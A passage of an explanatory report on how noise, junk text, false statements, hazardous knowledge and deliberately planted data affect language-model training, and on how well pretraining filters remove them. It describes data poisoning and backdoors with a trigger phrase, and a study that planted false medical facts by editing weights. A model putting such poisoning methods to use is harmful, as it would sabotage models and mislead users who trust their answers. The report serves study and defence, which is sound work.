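# Training language models on corrupted or partly poisoned data, and what the results mean for data filtering

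## What is corrupted training data, and what is a filter meant to achieve?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and it learns nearly everything it can do from the text its developers train it on. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better. Developers repeat this step over trillions of tokens. Nobody can read that much text beforehand, and some of it is garbled, false, abusive, useful for making weapons, or written to sabotage the model. A data filter is an automatic procedure that labels such text and removes it before the model trains on it.

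Researchers study what filtering achieves by training models on text with known flaws, which they often add themselves, and comparing the results with those of a model trained without the flawed text.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and most outside text enters here. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download), was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company began with 245 billion raw web pages from outside suppliers and Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. General web pages made up 40% of the final training text, computer code about 35%, and scientific and technical material about 24%, some of it transcribed from PDF files by software. Anyone who can put up a web page or publish code has some chance of contributing to a mixture like this.

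A shorter annealing phase, also called midtraining, comes late in pretraining and gives more weight to high-quality or specialised text. Beam's annealing phase used 950 billion tokens. Reflection AI drew on academic papers, licensed textbooks and the records of software projects on GitHub, and had other language models rewrite much of this material as exercises and tutorials, which may contain mistakes added in the rewriting. Research models are smaller but can be trained in the same two phases. For *Deep Ignorance*, a study led from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 500 billion tokens and then annealed them on 50 billion.

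Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. It usually starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Developers watch this material more closely than pretraining data, but outside text still gets in through borrowed task collections and through the web pages that the model opens when a task involves searching. Once a model's parameters are public, anyone can also fine-tune it on data that the developer cannot filter.

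### Five kinds of bad data

*Random noise* carries no message. Reflection AI found that its transcription software, when given blank or faded pages, sometimes printed the same line over and over or counted upwards without end. Mohri (2026) created noise deliberately in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* by shuffling the words of ordinary documents.

*False statements* are fluent but wrong. An example is a well-written encyclopaedia entry that gives the wrong date for a treaty. Mohri gives non-factual text that looks just like high-quality text as an example of data that could do real harm, though he did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

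*Accurate but dangerous knowledge*, such as the contents of a sound laboratory paper on altering a virus, is a problem because it is accurate. Researchers seldom work with the truly dangerous material. Instead, they test models on proxy knowledge, which is comparatively harmless expert knowledge from the same field. They usually use WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that experts wrote for this purpose.

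*Toxic or harmful text* includes forum threads full of racial abuse and chat logs in which someone willingly helps with a fraud. Such text may contain hardly any facts worth hiding, but a model could learn to behave in the same way.

*Deliberately planted text* is put in the training data by someone who wants to change the model, a practice called data poisoning. A poisoner might publish pages in which an odd phrase always precedes gibberish, hoping that a model trained on them will produce gibberish whenever a user types the phrase. The phrase is called the trigger, and the planted behaviour is called a backdoor. Planted text can also be false or toxic, or look ordinary. Only its purpose distinguishes it from other text, and that purpose may not be apparent from reading it.

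### Three claims for a filter

A developer who has filtered the data might be claiming any of three things about the model.

To claim ignorance for a model is to claim that it does not know something. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of an open-weight model "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card (the document a developer publishes alongside a model) quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Outsiders can't do much with such a statement. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering harmful content, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked that the removal had worked.

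Harmlessness is the claim that the model does not tend to behave in harmful ways, such as insulting people or going along with a request to defraud them. A model can have such a tendency, or propensity, without any special knowledge. Developers easily confuse this claim with the previous one. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage, since this might leave models both "less capable" of such behaviour and "less inclined" to it. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the other.

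Integrity, the claim that nobody has tampered with the model through its data, is hard to test. An examiner can test for ignorance with a quiz and for harmlessness by watching how the model responds to many different requests. But an examiner who doesn't know the trigger may question a backdoored model for weeks and notice nothing.

A filter can succeed at removing knowledge and still leave a model that gives false answers. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining, and the filtered models did badly on medical questions, as intended. But some of the models' answers were coherent and completely false, which could mislead a patient. One named cancer as a possible cause of dry lips.

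### Recall, misses and false positives

Most filters give each document a score and remove everything above a threshold. Recall is the share of unwanted text that the filter catches. Unwanted text that it leaves in is a miss, and harmless text that it removes is a false positive. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the number of false positives. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, regard this trade-off as inevitable because dangerous and useful material often appear in the same document, and some material can be used for both good and bad ends. Developers therefore have to choose which kind of error to favor. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered biology text, chose to remove too much rather than let dangerous documents through. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and found that the more aggressive filters weakened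 their models generally.

How much bad text remains depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of the original text that is bad, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless text that the filter removes. Of the bad text, a fraction 1 − r survives, so the misses make up p(1 − r) of the original corpus. Of the harmless text, which is 1 − p of the corpus, a fraction 1 − f survives. Dividing the surviving bad text by everything that survives gives its new share:

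p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Take a corpus of 500 billion tokens with p = 0.1%, and a filter with r = 99% and f = 5%.

| | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad tokens | 500 million | 495 million | 5 million |
| Harmless tokens | 499.5 billion | about 25 billion | about 474.5 billion |

The filter reduces the bad share from 0.1% to about 0.001%, or roughly one token in 95,000. It also removes about fifty harmless tokens for every bad one, so its precision, the share of removed tokens that are actually bad, is only about 2%. Precision is this low even with a false-positive rate of 5% because bad text is so rare that 5% of the harmless text far exceeds all of the bad text.

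Reflection AI reports results for an easier job, detecting repetitive pages. Its detector has a recall of 92.0% and a precision of 89.5%, and wrongly flags 0.06% of clean pages. These figures imply that about 0.55% of pages were repetitive before filtering, and the formula puts the remaining share at about 0.04%. Even here recall was hard to measure, because a plain random sample would have held too few repetitive pages. The company instead sampled suspicious pages more heavily and corrected for this in the arithmetic. Recall gets harder to measure as the bad text gets rarer. In the worked example, a person checking for misses would read about 95,000 tokens of filtered text for each bad token found.

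### The share left and the amount left

Only one token in 95,000 in the filtered corpus is bad, but that still amounts to 5 million bad tokens. Whether the share or the total matters depends on how the model learns. If the effect of bad text depends on how much good text the model also sees, the share matters, and a larger corpus with the same share is no more dangerous. If some fixed number of bad examples is enough to affect the model, the total matters, and the danger grows with the corpus. A corpus of Beam's size, with the same p, r and f, would still be only 0.001% bad after filtering but would contain about 238 million bad tokens.

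The share of bad tokens can even rise while their number stays the same. Suppose the filter in the example removed half of the harmless text instead of 5%. The same 5 million bad tokens would remain, but their share would double to about 0.002%. Developers also tend to replace what they remove, so that a filtered and an unfiltered model train on the same number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues did this by training on their filtered data slightly more than once, so any bad text that survived could be repeated too.

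There is some evidence that small amounts matter. Shilov and colleagues cite findings that a small absolute quantity of malicious text can be enough to influence a model's behaviour even as datasets grow (about 250 documents, in an experiment that a later section describes). In *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to keep medical knowledge out of a model, the largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. That is a fiftieth of the 5 million tokens the filter missed in the example. The comparison is imperfect because the 100,000 tokens were concentrated in training after pretraining, and missed tokens scattered through hundreds of billions of others may have less effect. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss the 5 million just because they are 0.001% of the text.

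The formula also rests on two unstated assumptions. First, it treats p as known, but in practice p depends on the labeller. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that a collection with "0%" unsafe images is at 0% only according to the labeller that sorted it. When other judges reviewed 7.85 million images that had passed, a majority of the judges called 1.0% of the images unsafe, or about 78,000. Second, the formula treats all misses as alike, but they may cluster in one subfield or appear as short passages in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that could produce basic French when prompted, even though it was trained on English documents that only occasionally contained a little French.

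### Negative and null results

A negative result, in the chapters that follow, is either an intervention that did not help or a safeguard that did not hold.

A filter can perform well on sample documents and still fail to reduce what a model learns. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of labelling text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using sample documents written by a language model. The best labeller was a large model working from written rules, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 out of 1. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining text, the resulting model scored slightly higher on a test of weapons knowledge than an unfiltered one. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic samples. A filter's effect may also not last. In *No Safe Dose*, filtering reduced the rate of unsafe pictures,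 but fine-tuning on images that all four of the study's judges had labelled safe raised it again.

A null result, where an experiment finds no difference between two models, needs more care because the experiment may have been unable to detect one, especially if the models were small. The filter that Chen and colleagues chose lowered the score on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing scores 25% on a four-choice test, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, and the filter removed a third of that. If a smaller unfiltered model had scored 26%, even a perfect filter could have produced a drop of only one point, and the experimenters might reasonably have concluded that filtering does nothing. In early trials, Rathi and Radford's smaller models were too weak on question-answering tests to show whether filtering worked. O'Brien and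 colleagues kept training until their unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, so that it had enough knowledge for the effect of filtering to be measurable.

The test can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%. A model with no knowledge of biology could learn this strategy, and its score would make a successful filter look like a failure. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, and built a second version of the test in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

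Evidence that a filter works also calls for caution. An attack that fails to bring back removed knowledge is a null result, and a stronger attack might have succeeded, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge about their own attacks. A filter that works on a small model also may not work on a large one. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. They think the trend could reverse at larger scales, where a sufficiently capable model might learn the filtered content from the few samples that the filter missed.

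## How much do noise, junk text and false statements damage a model's abilities?

Random noise is the easiest kind of bad text to spot and seems to do the least harm. Junk text seems to do more harm, especially when it closely resembles useful text. False statements may hardly affect a model's test scores, even when the model repeats them.

### Random noise

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, pretrained small GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens of web text. To imitate the gibberish from badly decoded web pages, they drew tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, making about 100 of the tokens more frequent than the rest. This noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data. They measured each model's next-token loss on clean text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the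 probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better.

With 5% noise the loss rose by 0.2%, and with 20% noise it rose by about 1%. In a model with 774 million parameters, 5% noise raised the loss from 2.82 to 2.83 after 100,000 training steps, so the model's typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean) fell from about 5.96% to 5.90%. Some of the increase came from spending fewer training steps on clean text. When Ru and colleagues compared models that had spent the same number of steps on clean text, the gap was even smaller.

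The noise does so little because a model predicts each token from the text before it, and gibberish follows gibberish. If no passage of clean text could be mistaken for noise, the loss on the mixture splits into two parts:

L(mixture) = q · L(noise) + (1 − q) · L(clean)

Here q is the share of noise. The two parts compete only for the model's parameters, and the noise has little to offer in that competition. Nobody can predict an evenly random choice among some 50,000 tokens better than one time in 50,000, however large the model. Ru and colleagues treat this as an exchange in which the model gives up a small amount of probability, ε, on clean text and gains ε/k on noise. For small ε, the exchange lowers the total loss only if

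q / (k · p(noise)) > (1 − q) / p(clean)

where p(noise) and p(clean) are the model's typical probabilities before the exchange. With random noise k is large, so the exchange rarely pays. As this would predict, the loss on the noise itself fell very slowly during training.

A model can have nearly the same loss as a clean model and still be less useful. Ru and colleagues also froze their models and trained small classifiers on the models' internal features, the numbers a model computes from a text to make its prediction. The classifiers judged the sentiment of reviews and the topic of newsgroup posts. The researchers report a 1.5% drop in accuracy for one model, even though its loss was lower than that of another noisy model. But this model had trained on a special kind of noise, with tokens clustered in one part of the vocabulary. The drop also appeared only with the simplest classifier,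 a linear one, which averaged 69.8% accuracy, against 71.2% for the clean model. With a small neural network as the classifier, both models scored about 71%. Ordinary random noise made no clear difference even at 20%.

Loss and later performance can therefore diverge, but they diverged only slightly in this experiment. The loss depends only on the final probabilities, and two models can reach similar probabilities with differently arranged features. A linear classifier can only add the features up with fixed weights, so its performance depends heavily on how they are arranged. The information was probably still in the model, but in a form the classifier could use less easily.

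A more important reason not to rely on the loss is that it averages over every token in the test text, and very few of those tokens depend on knowing any particular fact. A model could fail to learn thousands of rare facts and its average loss would be barely higher.

### Junk text that crowds out rare facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the loss of facts directly. They invented people, gave each one a random birth date, university, employer and other details, and turned these into short biographies. Because the details were random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model must have stored to complete the biographies as accurately as it did. GPT-2 models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times.

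In the next experiment, only one training token in eight came from the useful biographies. The rest was junk, drawn from the biographies of 100 million other invented people, so many that most never appeared in training. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, which made training eight times as long. Even so, the model stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. In a model with 10 million parameters, that is roughly the difference between storing the details of 200,000 people and those of 10,000.

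More training recovered much of this loss. After 300, 600 and 1,000 exposures per fact, the junk-trained models stored 3, 1.5 and 1.3 times less than a clean model with 100 exposures. The last figure understates the loss because the clean model had only a tenth of the exposures. Compared with a clean model that also had 1,000 exposures, the junk-trained model would store about 2.6 times less.

The model learned almost nothing from the junk, so the junk did not use up its storage. It more likely interfered with the learning. Each junk biography pulls the parameters towards a fact that will not come up again, and some of these changes undo what the model had begun to store about the useful people. Two variations of the experiment fit this explanation. In one, all the junk came from the same 1,000 people, repeated many times, and the useful knowledge did not suffer. A model soon learns such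 a small set, and further repeats then change its parameters very little. In the other, Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, and the 20-fold loss shrank to a twofold one. With 300 exposures to each useful biography, this model stored as much as a model trained without junk did with 100.

The special token presumably lets the model learn that facts following it tend to recur, so that it stores those facts and adjusts less to others. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting a web address such as wikipedia.org in front of each document for the same purpose. The model could then learn from the text which sites are rich in knowledge, without being told which are reliable. This is less drastic than filtering, because a misjudged document stays in the training data. However, it doesn't help a developer who wants to keep the model from learning something.

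A few tokens are enough to tell gibberish from prose, but a junk biography looks exactly like a useful one. This may be why the damage differed so much between the two experiments, although their shares of bad data and their measures are too different for a direct comparison.

The facts affected by the junk were also relatively rare in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that the capital of the United States might appear a million times in one pass through Common Crawl. Testing a model only on such well-known facts could make the junk seem harmless.

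### Junk text late in training

Both of these experiments included the bad text from the start of training. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) instead continued pretraining four finished models on posts from Twitter/X. They defined junk in two ways. Engagement junk was short posts with more than 500 likes, replies and reposts, and its control group was long posts with none. Quality junk was posts that another language model flagged for clickbait, conspiracy theories, unsupported claims and similar content, and its control group was posts that the same model judged to be good. Each dataset held only 1.22 million tokens. The researchers trained the models for three passes over the data, then briefly fine-tuned them all on instructions.

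The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder part of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, when the models had to reason step by step.

| Model | Before | Engagement: control | Engagement: junk | Quality: control | Quality: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
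| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 89.7 |

Llama 3 was by far the most sensitive. Its reasoning score fell steadily as the share of engagement junk rose, from 72.1% with no junk to 71.2% at 20% junk, 69.3% at 50%, 64.1% at 80% and 57.2% at 100%. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, its score fell from 89.7% to 71.0% over the same range. With quality junk, the reasoning score returned to the control group's level once 20% of the posts were good.

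In most of the wrong answers, the model had skipped some or all of the reasoning. Training on short posts probably leads to short answers, but length was only part of the cause. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the gap between junk and control was 16.6 points, compared with 10 points when they selected by length alone. It is unclear what popular posts have in common that would cause this. Their vocabulary was about as varied as that of the control posts, and exact duplicates were rarer among them (5.1% against 14.1%), so a filter for repetitive text would have removed more of the control group than of the junk.

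Without the control groups, it would also be easy to overstate the effect of junk. Llama 3 lost 20 points after training on engagement junk, but it also lost 5 points after training on long, unpopular posts, so some of the damage came from training on tweets at all. In a later check, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 lost 5 points on ARC questions without step-by-step reasoning. This suggests that large models are not immune, but the check had no control group, so it doesn't show how much of the drop was due to junk.

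Training on clean data only partly repaired the damage. Xing and colleagues tried up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text, and separately increased the instruction data from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, with the largest set containing almost five times as many tokens as the junk. The instruction data helped more, but the best repaired model still scored 17.3 points below the original on reasoning and 9 points below it on long texts. They conclude that the junk had changed the model deeply. The result holds for the amounts of data they tried, which are tiny by pretraining standards, and a developer could train on a thousand times as much clean text.

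When the training steps were a tenth as large, the RULER gap between junk and control shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. The gap on hard ARC questions answered without step-by-step reasoning hardly changed, going from 4.6 points to 4.1, although both groups scored higher. Smaller steps also made the models learn less from the new text, good or bad.

### Text written by other models

Language models write a growing share of the text on the web, and a new model trained on that text picks up earlier models' mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for the damage this can cause. According to a summary by Ru and colleagues, models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models first lose the rare parts of the original data and eventually produce nonsense.

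In practice, web text is a mixture of human and machine writing. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked whether the human part is enough to prevent the collapse. They worked out the answer mathematically for linear regression, a much simpler kind of learning in which a program fits a weighted sum to examples. The core of the result already appears with a single weight. Suppose that the true rule is y = w·x, and that a share q of the examples follows a slightly wrong rule, y = (w + δ)·x. A least-squares fit to a very large mixture settles on the weighted average of the two rules:

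fitted weight = (1 − q)·w + q·(w + δ) = w + qδ

If the inputs have a variance of 1, the average squared error on real data is then q²δ². Adding more examples in the same proportions leaves this error exactly where it is. For the general case, Dohmatob and colleagues prove that

test error ≈ B + V + ζ

where B and V are the ordinary errors, bias and variance, which a learner can reduce with more data. The additional term, ζ, comes from the mismatch between real and synthetic examples. As the data grow it approaches q² times the size of the mismatch, and it disappears only if the synthetic share does.

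The collapse is called "strong" because some error remains however much data is added, and as little as 1% of synthetic data can cause it. The remaining error can still be small. In the limiting formula, a synthetic share of 1% leaves one ten-thousandth of the error that wholly synthetic data would leave, and a share of 10% leaves one hundredth. This matters to a developer who expects every increase in data to improve the model, but a user might never notice it.

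Under the formula, synthetic text does less harm when it is added to real text than when it replaces it. If it replaces all of the real text, q is 1 and the error floor takes its full value. If a developer keeps the real text and adds an equal amount of synthetic text, q is one half and the floor is a quarter as high. Unlike replacement, addition also enlarges the dataset, which reduces V, so it may do more good than harm where real data are scarce. Other theorists have reached more hopeful conclusions about mixtures. According to Dohmatob and colleagues, Bertrand and colleagues found conditions under which repeated training stays stable, and Seddik and colleagues calculated limits on how much synthetic data a training set can hold without collapsing. Part of this disagreement is over words, since "collapse" can mean either a small permanent error floor or a gradual decline into nonsense.

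It is less clear how well results from linear regression apply to language models. Dohmatob and colleagues report that experiments with GPT-2 models on machine-written stories agree with their theory. They also find that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more, though the theory predicts that this reverses once a model is large enough relative to its dataset. In an earlier paper, *A Tale of Tails* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues described other patterns of decline, including the "un-learning" of particular skills, and tested their theory on an arithmetic model and on Llama 2. These results don't establish what happens when developers select synthetic text carefully, as Reflection AI presumably did with the rewritten textbooks in Beam's annealing phase. Dohmatob and colleagues note that no one has yet studied such selection rigorously.

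Synthetic data here means any examples that follow a different rule from the real ones, whoever wrote them, so the mathematics also applies to consistent human errors. Independent random errors in the answers only add to V and average out as the data grow, but errors that all point the same way do not average out.

### False statements

A false statement that many documents repeat is an error of this consistent kind. Its share of the whole corpus is a poor guide to its effect, because it can be a tiny part of the corpus and still appear in most of the documents on its subject. An ideal model, with the lowest possible next-token loss, would assign probabilities that match the frequencies in its training text. If 90 documents give the right dose of a drug and 10 give the same wrong dose, this model would assign the wrong dose a probability of 10%. Now suppose a corpus of 500 billion tokens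 has only 5 accurate documents on a rare drug interaction and 20 false ones of 500 tokens each. The false documents are 0.000002% of the corpus but 80% of the documents on the interaction. Real models depart from this ideal, since they also draw on related facts and on signs of a document's reliability.

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights so that it would give incorrect biomedical answers, and tested the method on 1,025 false facts. The model repeated the errors in its output, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. A model that scores well on medical tasks can therefore still make specific, harmful errors. Because the researchers edited the weights directly, the study doesn't show how many false documents would have the same effect during training.

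The quality-junk results from the experiment by Xing and colleagues offer similar evidence. Posts could be classed as junk for containing misinformation, conspiracy theories or unsupported claims, yet Llama 3 reasoned as well after training on 80% junk as after training on none. This result is only suggestive, because the reasoning test used grade-school science questions, which were unlikely to reveal whether the model had picked up a conspiracy theory, and because Xing and colleagues did not separate misinformation from other kinds of junk.

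Developers might see the precision of such errors as an opportunity. Some researchers have deliberately taught models false biology as a safeguard, and a later section describes the results.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss contamination

A benchmark averages over many questions, so it is good at detecting broad damage. ARC's harder part has 1,172 questions, and at a score of around 72% the sampling error is about 1.3 points. Llama 3's loss of 15 points relative to the control group is far larger than that. But suppose that false documents change 5 of a model's answers from right to wrong on a medical test of 1,000 questions. The score drops by half a point, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.5 points at 60% accuracy. To notice the damage, the developer would have to know which 5 questions to check.

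Multiple-choice tests miss some errors entirely because they typically count only the answer that the model rates highest. In the drug dose example, the model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, so it gets full marks. But chat assistants often pick answers at random according to their probabilities, and one patient in ten would then receive the wrong dose. Asking the same question many times would reveal the error, though it would take much more computation.

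Researchers who plant the bad data themselves know what to test for and have a clean model for comparison, while a developer normally has neither advantage. Without a control group, Xing and colleagues would have blamed junk for all 20 points of Llama 3's decline. A developer with a single contaminated model might not see any decline, because the model has no earlier score for comparison and may still do better than last year's model.

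Evaluators would make benchmarks more sensitive by asking about rare facts, sampling repeatedly, and training small models on clean data for comparison. But these methods help only with damage that someone has thought to look for, so a model with a backdoor can still score normally.

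## How well does removing dangerous text work, and how many misses can it stand?

Noise, junk and falsehoods tend to make a model worse, but accurate text about dangerous biology makes it better at biology. A developer who removes such text therefore hopes to lower the model's scores on one narrow subject without changing the others. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on models with 6.9 billion parameters and published the filter's design, code and costs.

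### A filter in two stages

O'Brien and colleagues built the filter from the 24,453 papers behind WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge. They had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, go through 15,231 of the papers and pick out technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. The same model then judged whether each term had to do with biological risk. After dropping terms that were too common in general biology papers, the researchers had 6,178 left, ranging from "canarypox virus" to "bioinformatics".

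A program searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, which made up 91.58% of the pretraining documents, stay in the training data without further checks. This search takes very little compute, but a word list cannot separate a virology paper from a news story that mentions a virus, so in the second stage a classifier examines the flagged documents. The classifier is a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. Their original examples were nearly all scientific papers, which don't look much like web pages, so they had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, articles and exams. They also added real web pages that Llama had labelled.

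The classifier processes a long document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk contains proxy knowledge. The filter removes the whole document if the estimate for any chunk is above 1.05%. Because this threshold is so low, the filter removes many documents that the classifier rates as almost certainly harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues focused on two filters. The "strong" filter removes every document that the keyword list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents (about 34.5 million of 410 million) and 9.36% of annealing documents. The "weak" filter treats the pretraining data the same way but uses the classifier in the annealing phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. To keep scientific text about as common as before, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

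Building and running the filter took at most 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training a model, and about half of those went to rewriting the example papers. The share of machine time was larger. The filtering run used 80 graphics processors for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training one model. Much of the difference between the two shares probably comes from work such as the keyword search, which the count of operations leaves out. A developer needs to filter each dataset only once, however many models it trains on the result.

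The weak filter mistakenly removed some harmless documents. A random sample of the documents it removed included an encyclopaedia entry on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying.

Its misses are harder to assess. The keyword list had a recall of 98.0% on labelled test documents, but the unwanted documents were WMDP-Bio papers and rewritten versions of them, and the list came from papers in the same collection. Recall rose to 98.2% in a larger test that added 1,027 unwanted web documents. This test did not measure how often the list misses unwanted text on ordinary web pages, because Llama had labelled only pages that the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. The published figures imply about 194 misses in each test. O'Brien and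 colleagues did not measure recall on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They infer that it was high from how little the filtered models learned.

### What the filtered models knew

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the baseline model's web page, lists results for every filter strength. These include an "extra weak" filter, which removes a flagged document only if the classifier's estimate is above 50%. The multiple-choice column covers the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept. The completion column covers their second version of the test, which hides the choices from the model and takes as its answer the choice it gives the highest probability, after correcting for length. Random guessing would score 25% on both. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

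| Filter in pretraining / annealing | Annealing documents removed | Multiple choice | Completion | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Extra weak / extra weak | 2.02% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak / weak | 4.96% | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Strong / weak | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong / strong | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The fourth row is the "weak filter" from the main experiments of O'Brien and colleagues. Every filter except the extra weak one lowered the completion score to about chance. On multiple choice, the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above chance. Some of that margin may come from knowledge of ordinary biology that the filter rightly left in, and some from skill at eliminating unlikely answers, which helps only when the answers are shown side by side. The differences among the last three rows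 are too small to rank the filters, because each biology score has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points and each row represents a single model.

The filters had no detectable effect on general ability in these tests. The apparent gain from some filters comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. LAMBADA is an erratic measure for these models, since the unfiltered model's score on it fell from 63% to 47% during annealing. Without it, the averages for all five models lie between 58.3% and 59.2%.

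O'Brien and colleagues got similar scores without filtering by using circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to unwanted subjects. Its stronger form lowered the unfiltered model's scores to 27.4% on multiple choice and 24.4% on completion. The advantage of filtering appears when someone fine-tunes the model afterwards, which a later section examines.

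### Questions that gave away their answers

O'Brien and colleagues dropped nearly a third of the test's questions because three other language models could answer them from the choices alone. Without seeing the questions, those models chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 questions. If the three had guessed independently, they would all have been right on about 1.6% of questions, or 20.

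On these 405 "shortcut" questions, the unfiltered model scored 73.3% and the weakly filtered model scored 56.8%. The filtered model still scored far above chance, as expected if the questions can be answered without knowing the subject.

But the shortcut questions do test some knowledge. Filtering lowered the score on them by 16.5 points, more than on the other questions. A model that knows some virology may recognise the only true statement among four without needing the question. Removing these questions therefore probably excluded some real knowledge from the test along with the guesswork.

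The filter might also have lowered the score by removing examples of multiple-choice tests, leaving the model unused to the format. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained both models on 98,764 more documents in this format, after removing those that contained terms from the keyword list. The unfiltered model's score rose from 43.55% to 45.62%, and the weakly filtered model's from 33.87% to 35.83%. The gap between them hardly changed, so the filtered model's low score seems to come from a lack of knowledge.

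### Comparison with Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues filtered out text on a wider range of subjects, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their most accurate classifier, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model. It was nearly as accurate on their machine-written samples, with an F1 score of 0.94 compared with 0.96.

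They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. To give both the same number of documents, they drew the filtered set from a larger pool. They also read some of the text that the filter had removed and found that it matched what they were looking for. This checks the filter's precision but doesn't measure what it missed.

The two experiments are easier to compare if each result is expressed as a share of the unfiltered model's score above chance:

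share removed = (unfiltered score − filtered score) / (unfiltered score − 25%)

For O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter, this gives (43.55 − 33.87) / (43.55 − 25) = 9.68 / 18.55, or 52%. For Chen and colleagues, it gives 33%, as mentioned earlier.

| Experiment and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Share of above-chance score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, completion | 36.3% | 26.8% | 84% |
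| O'Brien and colleagues, without shortcut questions | 43.55% | 33.87% | 52% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, all WMDP-Bio questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, WMDP questions | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |

These figures do not show that one filter was better. The same weakly filtered model loses anywhere from 42% to 84% of its above-chance score, depending on how the questions are asked. Chen and colleagues do not mention removing shortcut questions, so the fairest comparison may be between that model's 42% and their 33%. Even that compares a biology test with one they used for several kinds of weapon. Their unfiltered model also started with much less knowledge.

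They also chose their threshold from a range. Stricter thresholds mostly reduced the model's knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the material they were removing. At the threshold they selected, they found no significant drop on any of their tests of harmless ability, though the mathematics results were noisy. A developer more worried about weapons than about losing some harmless scientific knowledge could have chosen a stricter threshold.

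### Filtering single tokens

Both of these filters remove whole documents. If a newspaper article about a farm contains one useful sentence about salmonella, a document filter has to either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford instead labelled individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology.

The experiments tested two ways of filtering out medical tokens. In loss masking, the model still sees the tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal leaves gaps in sentences, which masking avoids, but it gives the model less to learn from.

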